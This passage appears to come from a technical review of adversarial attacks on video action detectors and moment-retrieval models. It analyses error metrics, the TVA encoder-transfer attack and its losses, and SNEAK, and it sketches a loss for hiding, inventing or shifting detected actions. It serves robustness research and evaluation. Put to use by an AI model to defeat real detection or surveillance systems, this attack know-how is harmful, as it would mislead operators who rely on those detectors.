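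### Sorting the errors

Alwassel and colleagues built a diagnostic tool for temporal action detectors, known as DETAD, which sorts false positives into five types. The table applies their definitions to a true long jump from 10 to 20 seconds, with a tIoU threshold of 0.7:

| Error type | tIoU with the true action | Class | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double detection | 0.7 or more, but a higher-scoring detection already matches | right | A second long jump, 10.5–20.5 s |
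| Wrong label | 0.7 or more | wrong | Pole vault, 10.5–20.5 s |
| Localization | 0.1 to below 0.7 | right | Long jump, 12–22 s |
| Confusion | 0.1 to below 0.7 | wrong | Pole vault, 12–22 s |
| Background | below 0.1 | any | Long jump, 30–40 s |

DETAD analyses missed actions separately and counts an action as missed only if no detection matches it, even at very low confidence. An action whose detection score falls from 0.84 to 0.05 may therefore not count as missed, although a user with a confidence cut-off of 0.5 would not see it. The error types also depend on the overlap threshold. At an overlap threshold of 0.5, the long jump at 12 to 22 seconds is no longer an error, and the pole vault over the same interval changes from a confusion error to a wrong label error.

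To estimate how much each type of error matters, the tool removes all detections of that type and recomputes the accuracy. Alwassel and colleagues applied it to four leading entries in the 2017 ActivityNet challenge, and removing localization errors improved accuracy most for all four. But in *A New Multi-Domain Benchmark for Micro-Action Recognition and Detection* (2026), where the actions are small body movements, removing wrong labels helped most, raising average mAP by 4.5 points. An attack study therefore has to run the analysis on clean video as well, or it may attribute to the attack a weakness the detector already had. Zeng and colleagues made this comparison for corrupted video and found that corruption mainly increased localization errors.

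DETAD measures the effect of localization errors by removing the bad detections rather than correcting them, which can understate the damage from attacks on boundaries. Suppose an attack shifts the second long jump detection, which has a score of 0.88, far enough to fail the threshold. The ranked list is now true, false, and AP is 0.5. Removing the false detection leaves AP at 0.5, because the second ground-truth jump still has no match. DETAD's analysis would show no loss from localization errors, although the shifted boundary caused the entire loss. If the attack shifts the first detection instead, the list is false, true, and removing the false detection raises AP from 0.25 to 0.5, which is still half the clean value. Counting each error type before and after the attack would avoid this problem.

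### Vanished actions, moved boundaries and chosen results

Researchers in neighbouring fields report separately the outcomes that mAP combines into one score. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tests how well vision-language models locate objects in still images that contain an adversarial patch. It uses only images in which the model finds the object when a plain grey patch of the same kind is present, so the mere presence of a patch cannot explain a failure. It splits the failures into omission, where the model gives no valid box; substitution, where the box lands on the patch; and displacement, where the box lands somewhere else. The rates of these three failures add up to the attack success rate.

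A similar count would work for temporal action detection, with true actions in place of images. In the athletics video, the detector gets all four actions right before the attack. If the attack then makes the javelin throw vanish, relabels one long jump as a pole vault and shifts the other below the tIoU threshold, the success rate is 75%. Random noise with the same perturbation budget could serve as the control. Invented actions would need a separate count. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (Yu, Xu and Ghamisi, 2026), which studies pairs of satellite images, separates invented changes from suppressed changes and changes with the wrong label.

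*Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences* (2025) uses a cruder measure, dividing the number of detected boxes after the attack by the number before it. A ratio of 0 means the attack erased every box, and a ratio above 1 means extra boxes appeared. But a ratio of 1 could mean either that the attack had no effect or that it hid one object and added a false detection.

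*ActivityNarrated* (2026), which detects activities from body-worn motion sensors, measures boundary shift as the average of the start and end errors and reports it alongside tIoU and mAP. For an action that runs from 10 to 20 seconds, a detection at 12 to 22 seconds has an average error of 2 seconds. A detection at 10 to 25 seconds has the same tIoU of 0.67, but its start is exact and its end is 5 seconds late, so its average error is 2.5 seconds. A coach who needs the start of a run-up would be better served by the second detection despite its larger average error, so an attack study should report the two errors separately and say whether each boundary moved earlier or later. Boundary error doesn't account for actions that are no longer detected after an attack, and it can even improve if the attack deletes the least accurate detections.

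*WS-IMUBench* (2026), also on wearable sensors, compares the true and predicted labels moment by moment. Its error types include deletion (the model misses an action completely), fragmentation (it splits one action into several), insertion (it reports an action during background) and overfill (a detection extends past the start or end of the true action). Fragmentation is a useful addition for measuring attacks. If a perturbation in the middle of a pole vault splits the detection into two short ones, mAP might record a miss and two false positives, even though the two detections together cover most of the vault.

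A targeted attacker wants a particular result, so a general loss of accuracy may not help them. *DETOUR* (2026) studies backdoor attacks on image object detectors, in which the attacker plants a hidden trigger during training, and defines success separately for each aim. An attack meant to hide one class succeeds on an image only if the detector finds no objects of that class, and an attack meant to hide everything succeeds only if it finds no true objects. Applied to video, the first rule would count hiding one of two long jumps as a failure, even though mAP falls. For attacks that change a label, *One Object, Multiple Lies* (2025) requires the detector to report the attacker's chosen class at the original object's location, with an IoU above a set threshold. On a video, the detector would have to report, for example, a pole vault at the time of the long jump. Lu and colleagues' attack aims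 only to push features away from their clean values, so their results do not show how often an attacker could get a chosen result.

### When an attack takes effect and how long it lasts

All the measures so far treat the video as a whole. *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* (Shen, Liu and Ding, 2026) introduces measures of timing for a different task, in which a model outlines a chosen object in every frame. A frame is valid if the model scores above 0.3 on it without an attack, and a valid frame collapses if the attack lowers that score by at least half. Latency is the position of the first collapsed frame among the valid frames, divided by the number of valid frames. Coverage is the share of valid frames that collapse. If a video has 200 valid frames, of which 150 collapse, and the first to collapse is the tenth, latency is 5% and coverage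 is 75%.

On one benchmark, the paper's own attack had a latency of 5.5% and a coverage of 89.2%. An earlier attack, UAP-SAM2, had a latency of 52.5% and a coverage of 35.9%, so it typically took about half the video to have an effect. In a third measure, delayed coverage, the perturbation starts at a later frame and only the frames from there on are counted.

These measures would need some adjustment for temporal action detection. Most frames in THUMOS14 are background, where there is no correct detection to collapse, so true actions are a better unit than frames. If the attack leaves the first long jump intact, hides the javelin throw and the second long jump, and leaves the pole vault intact, latency and coverage are both two out of four. Many detectors also process the whole sequence at once, so a perturbation that starts at 300 seconds could in principle change the detection of the long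 jump at 62 seconds. Delayed coverage would ignore that failure, so a version for detectors should also count actions before the perturbation.

### Missed events and false alarms

Surveillance evaluations use measures closer to what an operator experiences. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs ActEV, short for Activities in Extended Video, which tests detectors on activities such as a person opening a vehicle door. These are tests of temporal detection itself, although some also require the location in the picture, and they measure ordinary errors, not attacks. NIST's *Draft ActEV SRL Eval Plan 2024* (2024) defines two rates at a score cut-off $\tau$:

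$$P_{\text{miss}}(\tau) = \frac{N_{MD}(\tau)}{N_{\text{TrueInstance}}} \qquad R_{FA}(\tau) = \frac{N_{FA}(\tau)}{\text{video duration in minutes}}$$

Here $N_{MD}$ is the number of missed activities, $N_{\text{TrueInstance}}$ the number of true ones and $N_{FA}$ the number of false alarms. The main score is the miss rate at 0.1 false alarms per minute, and average mAP is a secondary score. NIST computes the rates for each activity separately. At 0.1 per minute, a system would produce six false alarms an hour for each activity, or 120 an hour for all 20 activities in the plan. An attack could make such a system unusable just by adding false alarms.

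The matching rules tolerate large timing errors. The 2024 plan accepts any tIoU above 0.2, and NIST's *Phase3 ActEV 2021 SDL EvaluationPlan* (2021) requires only one second of overlap for activities that last at least a second. Under the 2021 rule, a detection from 19 to 29 seconds would match a true activity from 10 to 20 seconds, although its tIoU is 0.05. An attack on boundaries therefore hardly changes the miss rate.

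The 2021 plan accounts for part of such an error in another way, by measuring false alarms as time. It divides the time during which the system reports more instances of an activity than there are by the time without that activity, so a detection that is too short adds nothing. In a ten-minute video, the detection from 19 to 29 seconds adds 9 seconds of false time to 590 seconds without the activity, or about 0.015. One of the plan's scores fixes this value at 0.02, so a single badly placed detection would account for three quarters of that value.

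NIST's main score can understate the effect of an attack because it allows a different cut-off for each set of results, whichever one produces 0.1 false alarms per minute. An operator would normally choose the cut-off on clean video and keep it. If an attack halved all scores, an evaluator could halve the cut-off too and report the same miss rate as before, but an operator who kept the cut-off at 0.5 would miss every action in the athletics video. Evaluators can expose this failure by fixing the cut-off on clean video and then reporting both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate under attack.

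## Attacks computed on the public encoder alone

Anyone can download the weights of the video encoder VideoMAE. Lu and colleagues tested how much damage an attacker can do with these weights and no other knowledge of the detector. Their transfer attack, the Transferable Video Attack (TVA), uses the public encoder as its surrogate. They ran it on THUMOS14 and Charades, so the results are direct evidence about temporal action detection.

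### What the attacker needs

Most earlier transfer attacks on video assume that the attacker knows the victim's task. To attack a clip classifier, for instance, the attacker trains a surrogate on the same dataset with the same labels. TVA needs only the encoder's weights and the video to perturb. It trains no surrogate and requires no knowledge of the victim's task, training data, head or outputs. For the athletics video, the attacker would need to alter the file before the detector processes it, but would not need to know whether the software looks for javelin throws or for spectators climbing the fence.

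*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) assumes much the same attacker, but for classification models. It also assumes that the perturbations still work after a developer fine-tunes the encoder. This is harder to achieve because fine-tuning makes the victim's encoder differ from the public one.

TVA has no labels or scores to use, so it attacks the features. The encoder $f$ turns a clean video $x$ into a sequence of feature vectors $z = f(x)$ and the perturbed video into $z^{\text{adv}} = f(x + \delta)$. Each vector has 768 numbers in VideoMAE-base. The attack increases a loss computed from the two sequences.

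### The three losses

The loss is a plain sum of three terms:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{L1}} + L_{\text{Bi-con}} + L_{\text{TC}}$$

The distance loss adds up the absolute changes in all the features:

$$L_{\text{L1}} = \lVert z^{\text{adv}} - z \rVert_1$$

Raising the L1 term moves the features away from their clean values. Lu and colleagues write that the term promotes sparse deviations, but an L1 term has that effect when an optimiser lowers it. When the attack raises it, a unit of change adds the same amount to the term in any of the 768 numbers, so the loss does not favour concentrating the change in a few of them.

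The contrast loss compares each moment of the video with the others. One half starts from the clean features:

$$L_{\text{clean}\to\text{adv}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_i^{\text{adv}}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(z_i \cdot z_j^{\text{adv}}/\tau)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of frames in the batch, the dot product measures how similar two vectors are, and $\tau$ is a constant called the temperature. The fraction is close to 1 when the perturbed version of frame $i$ resembles the clean frame $i$ much more than any other perturbed frame does. The other half, $L_{\text{adv}\to\text{clean}}$, swaps the roles of clean and perturbed features, and $L_{\text{Bi-con}}$ is the average of the two.

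TVA raises this contrastive loss, which makes each perturbed frame harder to match with its own clean version. The paper states its objective as maximising the loss, and its update rule adds the sign of the gradient. Lowering the total loss would not work as an attack, because the distance loss would then pull the perturbed features back to the clean ones. The paper says that the contrastive loss "aligns" clean and perturbed features and promotes similarity between the two versions of a frame, but that describes ordinary contrastive training, which lowers the loss.

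The gradient shows where the features go instead. For one perturbed vector $z_i^{\text{adv}}$, the half that starts from perturbed features has the gradient

$$\frac{1}{n\tau}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{n} q_j z_j - z_i\right)$$

where the weights $q_j$ add up to 1 and are largest for the clean frames most similar to $z_i^{\text{adv}}$. A step up this gradient subtracts the frame's own clean features and adds a weighted average of clean features from the whole batch. A moment in the middle of the javelin throw would lose its own features and take on those of other moments, perhaps the run-up or an athlete walking back. The distance loss gives no such direction, since any large change raises it.

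The temperature determines how sharply the loss responds to changes in similarity. Suppose a clean frame has a similarity of 0.90 with its own perturbed version, and 0.85 and 0.80 with two other perturbed frames. If the attack lowers the similarity of 0.90 to 0.84, the frame's loss rises from 0.007 to 1.32 at a temperature of 0.01, but only from 1.05 to 1.09 at a temperature of 1. In Lu and colleagues' tests, lower temperatures made the attack stronger, with the best results between 0.01 and 0.07. They used 0.01 for all the detection experiments.

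A theorem in the paper justifies averaging the two halves. It gives the gradient of the clean-to-perturbed half as a multiple of $z_i$ alone, so only the other half would involve other frames. The proof leaves out some terms, however. The vector $z_i^{\text{adv}}$ also appears in the denominators for all the other clean frames, and with those included the gradient becomes

$$\frac{1}{n\tau}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{n} p_k z_k - z_i\right)$$

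where $p_k$ is the share of $z_i^{\text{adv}}$ in the denominator for clean frame $k$. This has the same form as the other half's gradient, with different weights. The two gradients do differ, as the theorem concludes, but by less than its formulas suggest. The better argument for the two-way loss is experimental: it lowered mAP further than a one-way version and further than a loss that compared whole videos.

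The neighbour loss acts on consecutive perturbed vectors:

$$L_{\text{TC}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\left(1 - \cos(z_t^{\text{adv}}, z_{t+1}^{\text{adv}})\right)$$

Each term is 0 when two neighbouring vectors point in the same direction and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Raising the loss makes the features jump from one moment to the next. This could hurt a detector, because its neck combines neighbouring vectors, and these normally change gradually during an action. The idea draws on *Breaking Temporal Consistency* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2023), which used still images and an image model to build a single perturbation that works on many videos. TVA instead computes a new perturbation for every video.

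### What fine-tuning does to the gradient

The attacker computes gradients on the public encoder, but the best direction depends on the victim's. Another theorem in the paper gives an expression for the gap. Treat the encoder as $m$ blocks $f^1$ to $f^m$, and let fine-tuning add a change $h^i$ to block $i$. By the chain rule, each gradient is a product of one derivative per block, so the gap between the victim's gradient and the attacker's is

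$$\nabla L \cdot \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m}\left(\nabla f^i + \nabla h^i\right) - \prod_{i=1}^{m}\nabla f^i\right)$$

If two blocks have derivatives 2 and 3, the attacker's product is 6. If fine-tuning changes the derivatives to 2.1 and 2.8, the victim's product is 5.88, a gap of −0.12. Without fine-tuning, every $h^i$ is zero, and so is the gap.

For a frozen encoder with a new head, the theorem gives

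$$\nabla L \cdot \nabla h^g(z) \cdot \nabla f(x)$$

where $h^g$ is the difference between the victim's head and an original one. The last factor is the same for attacker and victim. An attacker who has the frozen encoder knows exactly how each pixel affects each feature, and lacks only the knowledge of which feature changes do most harm in the head. The comparison is idealised, since TVA uses no head at all and computes its loss directly on the features.

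Neither formula predicts how well an attack will transfer. The update uses only the sign of the gradient, so 5.88 and 6 in the example lead to the same step. Fine-tuning protects a pixel value only where it reverses the sign, and the theorem does not estimate how often this happens. The theorem also does not prove that the contrast loss narrows the gap. Lu and colleagues argue that the loss should do so, because it drives features away from their original meaning without targeting a particular task.

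### The experiment and its results

The surrogate was the original VideoMAE-base. The victims were ActionFormer, TriDet and DyFADet with frozen encoders, and AdaTAD with an adapted one. Lu and colleagues used 100 randomly selected videos per task, a budget of 8/255 and four steps of 2/255. TVA is a loss and needs an update rule, so they combined it with I-FGSM, MI-FGSM and Feature Tuning Mixup (FTM). FTM mixes attack-specific perturbations into clean features. In the rows without TVA, the update rules work on the same encoder without the contrast and neighbour losses. BSR is a variant that cuts frames into blocks, then shuffles and rotates them while computing the gradient.

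| Attack | ActionFormer | TriDet | DyFADet | AdaTAD | THUMOS14 average | Charades average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.40 | 49.85 | 49.85 | 53.17 | 50.82 | 31.50 |
| BSR | 46.11 | 46.99 | 50.30 | 52.50 | 48.98 | 24.96 |
| I-FGSM | 7.59 | 6.94 | 8.29 | 21.08 | 10.98 | 5.72 |
| MI-FGSM | 6.73 | 6.77 | 7.02 | 19.18 | 9.93 | 6.04 |
| FTM | 3.55 | 3.40 | 4.60 | 14.17 | 6.43 | 5.75 |
| TVA with I-FGSM | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 10.68 | 3.32 | 4.45 |
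| TVA with MI-FGSM | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 4.07 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| TVA with FTM | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 3.05 | 1.17 | 3.88 |

All figures are mAP in percent, averaged over tIoU thresholds. The paper gives a clean average of 50.07 on THUMOS14, but its four entries average 50.82, the figure used in the table. One of the two identical values of 49.85 may be a copying error, since the printed average would be correct if one of them were 46.86. The averages under attack all match their entries, and the 0.75-point discrepancy is small compared with the fall of nearly 50 points.

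On THUMOS14, plain I-FGSM causes four fifths of the drop in detection performance caused by TVA with MI-FGSM. I-FGSM dates from 2016 and needs only the publicly available encoder, so access to the encoder matters more than the new losses. TVA removes most of the remaining performance, and the difference is largest for AdaTAD, whose score falls from 19.18 with plain MI-FGSM to 4.07 with TVA.

The attack in the BSR row has the same budget and number of steps but leaves the THUMOS14 average almost unchanged, which suggests that small pixel changes do not automatically break these detectors. It is an imperfect control because steps that point in different directions partly cancel and can leave a smaller perturbation. Random noise that used the whole budget would be a better control.

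Slightly shifted boundaries can't account for an mAP near zero. The lowest overlap threshold on THUMOS14 is 0.3, and a detection that keeps its class and length still passes it after moving by just over half its length. For the 6.6-second javelin throw, that is about 3.5 seconds. Most detections of true actions must therefore have vanished, changed class, moved a long way or dropped below many false detections in the ranking.

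On Charades, TVA with MI-FGSM leaves 12% of the clean score, against about 2% on THUMOS14. The scoring may explain some of the difference. The Charades tIoU thresholds start at 0.1, and its actions are long compared with its videos. A detection covering an entire 30-second video has a tIoU of 0.43 with an average action of 12.8 seconds, enough to pass four of the nine thresholds. A detector that could no longer locate actions in time could therefore still score if it predicted the right class.

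Lu and colleagues repeated the tests with three random seeds. On THUMOS14, TVA with MI-FGSM averaged 1.50 (standard deviation 0.30) and plain I-FGSM averaged 9.19 (standard deviation 1.46), so the ranking of these two attacks is reliable. TVA with FTM averaged 1.48, so the difference between the two TVA variants in the table is not reliable.

### What each loss contributes

The paper also ran the attack with parts of the loss removed. These are the results on THUMOS14:

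| Losses | I-FGSM, average | I-FGSM, AdaTAD | MI-FGSM, average | MI-FGSM, AdaTAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 10.98 | 21.08 | 9.93 | 19.18 |
| Distance and neighbour | 9.90 | 20.15 | 9.07 | 17.91 |
| Distance and contrast | 4.00 | 12.43 | 1.42 | 4.84 |
| All three | 3.32 | 10.68 | 1.23 | 4.07 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from the contrast loss. With MI-FGSM, it lowers the average by 8.51 points, and adding the neighbour loss lowers it by another 0.19. For TriDet, adding the neighbour loss slightly weakens the MI-FGSM attack, raising the score from 0.26 to 0.44.

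The neighbour loss may have so little effect because of how the losses are scaled. As the paper defines them, the distance loss sums the changes in every feature at every time step, while the neighbour loss is an average that cannot exceed 2. All three losses have equal weight, and the update follows the sign of the combined gradient, so a weak term can change that sign only where the others nearly cancel. The ablation therefore shows that the neighbour loss adds little at this weighting, but a larger weight might give a different result.

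Lu and colleagues present the contrast loss as a remedy for the mismatch between the surrogate's gradients and the victim's. But in the ablation with I-FGSM, it also cuts ActionFormer from 7.59 to 0.94, and ActionFormer's encoder is frozen. If that encoder is the surrogate, there is no mismatch within it to correct. A simpler explanation is that a head makes more errors when features resemble another moment of the video than when they have merely moved. For example, it may report no throw at a time step whose features resemble the run-up.

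Momentum lowers the average by nearly two thirds with all three losses, but by only about a tenth with the distance loss alone. This may be partly because the attack takes only four steps. Each colour value starts unchanged and moves the full 8 levels only if all four steps go the same way, and a single step in the opposite direction leaves the change at 4. Momentum keeps the direction steadier, so more values can change by the full amount.

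The extra losses add almost no computing time because they use features that the encoder already produces. In a timing test on video question answering, a different task, TVA and plain MI-FGSM both took 9.83 seconds per example.

### Which encoder the victims use

How impressive the near-zero scores are depends on whether the victims use the attacker's encoder. The appendix lists ActionFormer, TriDet and DyFADet under the frozen case, which the paper defines as a new head on the attacker's encoder $f$. This suggests that all three use VideoMAE-base, but the paper never names their encoder. ActionFormer and TriDet may instead use I3D, because the paper says every model kept its original training settings and preprocessing, and the original versions of both used I3D for their main THUMOS14 results.

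The results favour VideoMAE-base over I3D as the encoder, because I-FGSM removed 85% of ActionFormer's mAP here but transferred poorly in the still-image tests by Dong and colleagues. If the encoder was VideoMAE-base, the attack was computed with full knowledge of everything up to the features, and only the head was unknown. If it was I3D, the perturbation transferred from an attention-based network to a convolutional one, which would be far more alarming.

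The results for variants designed to improve transfer support the same conclusion. Random resizing and padding left the THUMOS14 average at 10.81, almost the same as plain I-FGSM, and small shifts of the picture weakened the attack, leaving the average at 15.33. These methods keep a perturbation from fitting one network too closely, which helps little when the victim contains that network. The results on the frozen detectors are therefore best treated as evidence about a shared encoder. They do not measure how well a perturbation computed on VideoMAE would work against a detector built on InternVideo2.

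AdaTAD is the only victim whose encoder certainly differs from the public one. It withstands plain I-FGSM better, scoring 21.08 against 6.94 to 8.29 for the others, and keeps 40% of its clean score while ActionFormer keeps 15%. AdaTAD uses ActionFormer's head, so the head is unlikely to explain the difference between the two. The cause could be the adapters, which change the gradients, or AdaTAD's different way of encoding frames. The full attack removes most of this protection.

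The paper describes AdaTAD's encoder as fine-tuned, but training changes only the adapters, which add about 4 million parameters to VideoMAE-base's 86 million. Liu, Zhang and colleagues also trained a version in which all 86 million could change, which reached 70.1% on clean THUMOS14. Attacking that version would be a harder test of whether a perturbation survives fine-tuning, but it is not among Lu and colleagues' four victim models.

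### Why the clean scores are low

Before any attack, the detectors in the attack study scored well below their usual accuracy. In experiments by Liu, Zhang and colleagues on THUMOS14, an ActionFormer head scored 64.7% with stored VideoMAE-base features, and AdaTAD scored 71.5% with the same encoder. The attack study reports 50.40% and 53.17%, respectively. *Not All Layers Are Equal in Image-to-Video Transfer* (2026) reports scores between 69.0% and 70.8% for three ways of adapting VideoMAE for detection. *MambaTAD* reports 74.7% with the larger VideoMAE-Huge.

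Testing on 100 videos is unlikely to explain a gap of 14 to 18 points. Across three runs with different seeds, the clean scores had standard deviations of only 1.2 to 1.4 points, and each detector's mean was close to its figure in the main table. The encoder, preprocessing or training probably differed from the published set-ups.

A weak starting point can't explain a fall from 50.40 to 0.12, and a better-trained head on the same frozen features would probably fall sharply too. The result for AdaTAD is less certain. Adapting the encoder raised clean accuracy by 6.8 points in the original experiments, but AdaTAD leads ActionFormer by only 2.8 points in the attack study. The adapters may therefore have changed the features less here than in an AdaTAD detector that reaches 71.5%, and that stronger detector could score higher than 4.07 under the same attack.

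## Attacks aimed at start and end times

The Transferable Video Attack pushes features away from their clean values but does not control which detections fail. An attacker with access to the whole detector could choose the failure by computing gradients on the scores and times that the head outputs.

### A loss with a class term and a time term

Liu and colleagues describe two kinds of loss that developers use to train detectors. A classification loss, such as cross-entropy, acts on the action classes, and a boundary loss acts on the start and end times. An attacker can reuse both with false labels. In a generic form, the attacker lowers

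$$L(\delta) = \lambda_c \sum_{t \in S} \ell_{\text{class}}(p_t, c^*_t) + \lambda_b \sum_{t \in A} \left(|s_t - s^*| + |e_t - e^*|\right)$$

Here $p_t$ holds the class scores at time step $t$ of the perturbed video, and $s_t$ and $e_t$ are the start and end that the step reports. The attacker chooses the false class $c^*_t$, which may be "no action", and the false times $s^*$ and $e^*$. The set $S$ contains the steps whose class matters to the attacker, $A$ contains those that should report the false times, and the weights $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_b$ balance the two terms. In the athletics video, the choices might be:

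| Aim | Class term | Time term |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the javelin throw | "No action" from 252.0 to 258.6 s | Not needed |
| Invent a throw at 400 s | "Javelin throw" near 400 s | Gives the false throw a believable length |
| Move the throw 3.3 s later | "No action" before 255.3 s, "javelin throw" after | Pulls the times to 255.3 and 261.9 s |

Hiding an action takes more changes than inventing one. With a time step about every 0.13 seconds, some 50 steps fall within the throw, and the detector can still report the throw if any of them keeps a high score. Inventing a throw takes only one high-scoring step.

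The attacker mainly needs the time term to move the throw. On the clean video, the step at 257.0 seconds predicts a start 5.0 seconds earlier and an end 1.6 seconds later. The attack has to change these distances to 1.7 and 4.9 seconds. The class term is still necessary because TriDet computes the distance to the start as an average of bins numbered from zero, so it cannot be negative. The step at 255.0 seconds therefore cannot predict the target start of 255.3 seconds, and the attack has to suppress its detection.

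The attack also has to move every strong candidate for the throw. The shifted and original intervals have a tIoU of one third, so non-maximum suppression with a threshold of 0.5 would not remove an unshifted candidate. If one kept a high score, the list would contain the throw twice, once with the correct times.

Measuring the time term as a distance in seconds matters for large shifts, because it gives a gradient toward the target however far away the target is. One minus the tIoU would equal 1 for every interval that does not overlap the target, so it would have no gradient there.

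In some detectors, an attacker can target the boundaries by attacking classification. Liu and colleagues describe a module in the two-stage detector BMN that scores each time step as a start, an end or part of an action. Against such a detector, the attacker could lower the start score at 252.0 seconds and raise it at 255.3 seconds.

Researchers have used similar losses against object trackers, which draw a box around one object in each frame of a video. *Reproducibility Study on Adversarial Attacks Against Robust Transformer Trackers* (2024) describes RTAA, an attack that reverses the class labels and alters the box position labels. RTAA's loss is the difference between the tracker's losses on the true and altered labels. Another method, the IoU attack, needs no gradient from the tracker. It searches for noise that reduces the overlap between the boxes predicted with and without the noise,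 and between the current box and the previous one.

No published white-box or targeted attack appears to have optimised a loss of this kind against a temporal action detector's own scores and times. A white-box attack could hardly lower overall accuracy much further than Lu and colleagues did using only the encoder, since some of their scores were already below 1%. It is unclear how much control an attacker has, for example whether a perturbation can shift the detected times of one javelin throw by three seconds and leave the other detections unchanged.

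### SNEAK, an attack on moment retrieval

The closest full study is on a related task, moment retrieval, in which a model finds the video interval that matches a sentence. In *SNEAK*, Gou, Shi and colleagues (2021) attacked VSLNet, which treats the video as a text passage and the interval as an answer within it. They assumed white-box access to the model and its feature extractor, and knowledge of the possible queries.

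VSLNet gives each time step a probability of being the start and another of being the end. The attack raises the model's span loss,

$$L_{\text{span}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[-\log P_{\text{start}}(s) - \log P_{\text{end}}(e)\right]$$

where $s$ and $e$ are the true start and end steps. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the loss is 0.60. If an attack reduces both to 0.02, it rises to 3.91.

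This loss has no class term, because the sentence already specifies the event and VSLNet always returns an interval. The model therefore cannot miss an action as a detector can, but it can misplace the interval. The loss is also the same whether probability moves from the true start to the next time step or to one two minutes later, so SNEAK pushes the model's predictions away from the correct times without targeting a particular wrong interval.

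A perturbation computed for one sentence may fail for another with the same meaning. In Gou and colleagues' tests, an attack computed for the original query alone lowered the scores for reworded queries only slightly. To overcome this, they used WordNet, a database of word meanings, to write five variants of each query with at least two words replaced. SNEAK then solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le B} \ \min_{Q' \in \mathcal{Q}} \ L_{\text{span}}(V + \delta, Q')$$

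where $V$ is the stored sequence of video features, $\mathcal{Q}$ contains the original query and its variants, and $B$ limits the overall size of the perturbation. At each step, the attack finds the query with the lowest loss, which is the one the model still answers best, and moves the perturbation in the direction that raises that loss. If three queries had losses of 2.1, 0.4 and 1.7, the next step would work on the second. When the perturbation exceeds the limit, the attack scales it back. Gou and colleagues also tried averaging the loss over all the queries and picking one at random, which takes less computation but tends to weaken the attack.

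A detector with a fixed list of classes takes no query, so this protection against rewording is unnecessary. An attacker who knew the encoder but not the head could still apply the same max-min idea to several possible heads.

### From features back to pixels

The perturbation $\delta$ changes features, and an attacker can only change pixels. SNEAK deals with this in a second step, which searches for a pixel perturbation $\delta_{\text{px}}$ that reproduces the altered features:

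$$\min_{\delta_{\text{px}}} \ \mathrm{MSE}\left(E(x + \delta_{\text{px}}),\ V + \delta\right)$$

Here $E$ is the feature extractor, $x$ the original video and MSE the mean squared error. Splitting the attack saves memory because no single gradient computation has to include both the retrieval model and the extractor.

The weakness of this method is that there may be no small pixel change that produces the target features from the first step. The limit $B$ applies to the features, and the main text gives no pixel budget to compare with the 8/255 that Lu and colleagues used. It also does not make clear whether the reported scores come from the altered features or from videos fitted to them. Backpropagating through the extractor one snippet at a time would also save memory, while keeping every step within a pixel budget.

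To make the attack harder to notice, Gou and colleagues perturbed only part of the video. They ranked the snippets by the size of their feature perturbation, kept the largest perturbations and set the rest to zero. They justified this by treating each feature as independent of the others. That holds only if snippets do not overlap, because perturbing the frames of one snippet otherwise also changes its neighbours.

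### What SNEAK did to VSLNet

Gou and colleagues report the following results on TACoS, a dataset of cooking videos, with $B$ set to 7.5. Mean IoU is the tIoU averaged over all test queries.

| Share of features perturbed | Mean IoU, original query | Mean IoU, reworded queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.11% | 8.40–8.42% |
| 12.5% | 12.39% | 5.30–5.63% |
| 25% | 10.38% | 3.93–4.43% |
| 50% | 7.34% | 2.34–2.77% |

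The most heavily perturbed snippets cause most of the drop in score. Perturbing the first eighth of the features lowers the score by 11.7 points, and perturbing the next eighth lowers it by only 2.0 more. Strengthening the perturbation in the same snippets eventually has little further effect. With a quarter of the features perturbed, raising $B$ from 5 to 7.5 lowers the score from 16.30% to 10.38%, but raising $B$ to 10 lowers the score only to 10.33%.

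Most of the perturbation fell around the true interval and around the wrong interval that the model predicted instead. One would expect this from the span loss, because the start and end probabilities each sum to 1 over the video, so lowering them at the true times raises them elsewhere.

Replacing query words with synonyms cut VSLNet's score on unaltered video from 24.11% to about 8.4%, a larger drop than perturbing a quarter of the features caused. Some replacements may have changed the meaning, since a word's synonyms do not all fit every sentence. The five sets of variants also scored within about 0.02 points of one another, which is surprisingly close for different sentences. VSLNet may have returned much the same intervals whenever a query contained unfamiliar words. In either case, the model already did poorly on reworded queries without an attack on the video, so the wording partly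 explains their low scores under attack.

The results can't be used to predict how temporal action detectors would perform under attack. VSLNet kept 30% of its clean score with half the features perturbed, while ActionFormer kept less than 1% under the strongest encoder attack, but the two scores treat partial overlap differently. VSLNet's score is mean IoU, so a query whose predicted interval has a tIoU of 0.2 counts as 0.2 in the average. On THUMOS14, a detection with the same overlap would count as a false positive at every threshold.

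### Asking a language model when something happens

Some video language models can answer written questions about a video with start and end times. *A Survey on Video Temporal Grounding with Multimodal Large Language Model* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has to locate "person tidy up the floor" and answers "From 34.6 to 54.0 seconds." An attack on these times has to change the text the model writes. If the model writes one digit at a time, changing 34.6 to 84.6 moves the start by 50 seconds and changing it to 34.7 moves it by 0.1 seconds, but both change a single digit. A loss on the text gives both changes the same weight unless the attacker adds a term for the distance in seconds.

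*CAVALRY-V* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a loss that could be used to attack start and end times. The loss makes each word of the correct answer less likely and pushes the visual features away from their clean values. If the correct answer were a pair of times, the text part of the loss would act as a boundary loss. The experiments measured general video understanding, so they do not show how far an attack could move a reported time.

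Lu and colleagues tested questions about time using MVBench, a benchmark of 20 tasks with 200 multiple-choice questions each. *MVBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an action localization task in which the model chooses whether an action occurs at the beginning, in the middle, at the end or throughout the video. In the fine-grained action task, the model chooses what the person is doing from options such as watering, leaking, pouring and planting.

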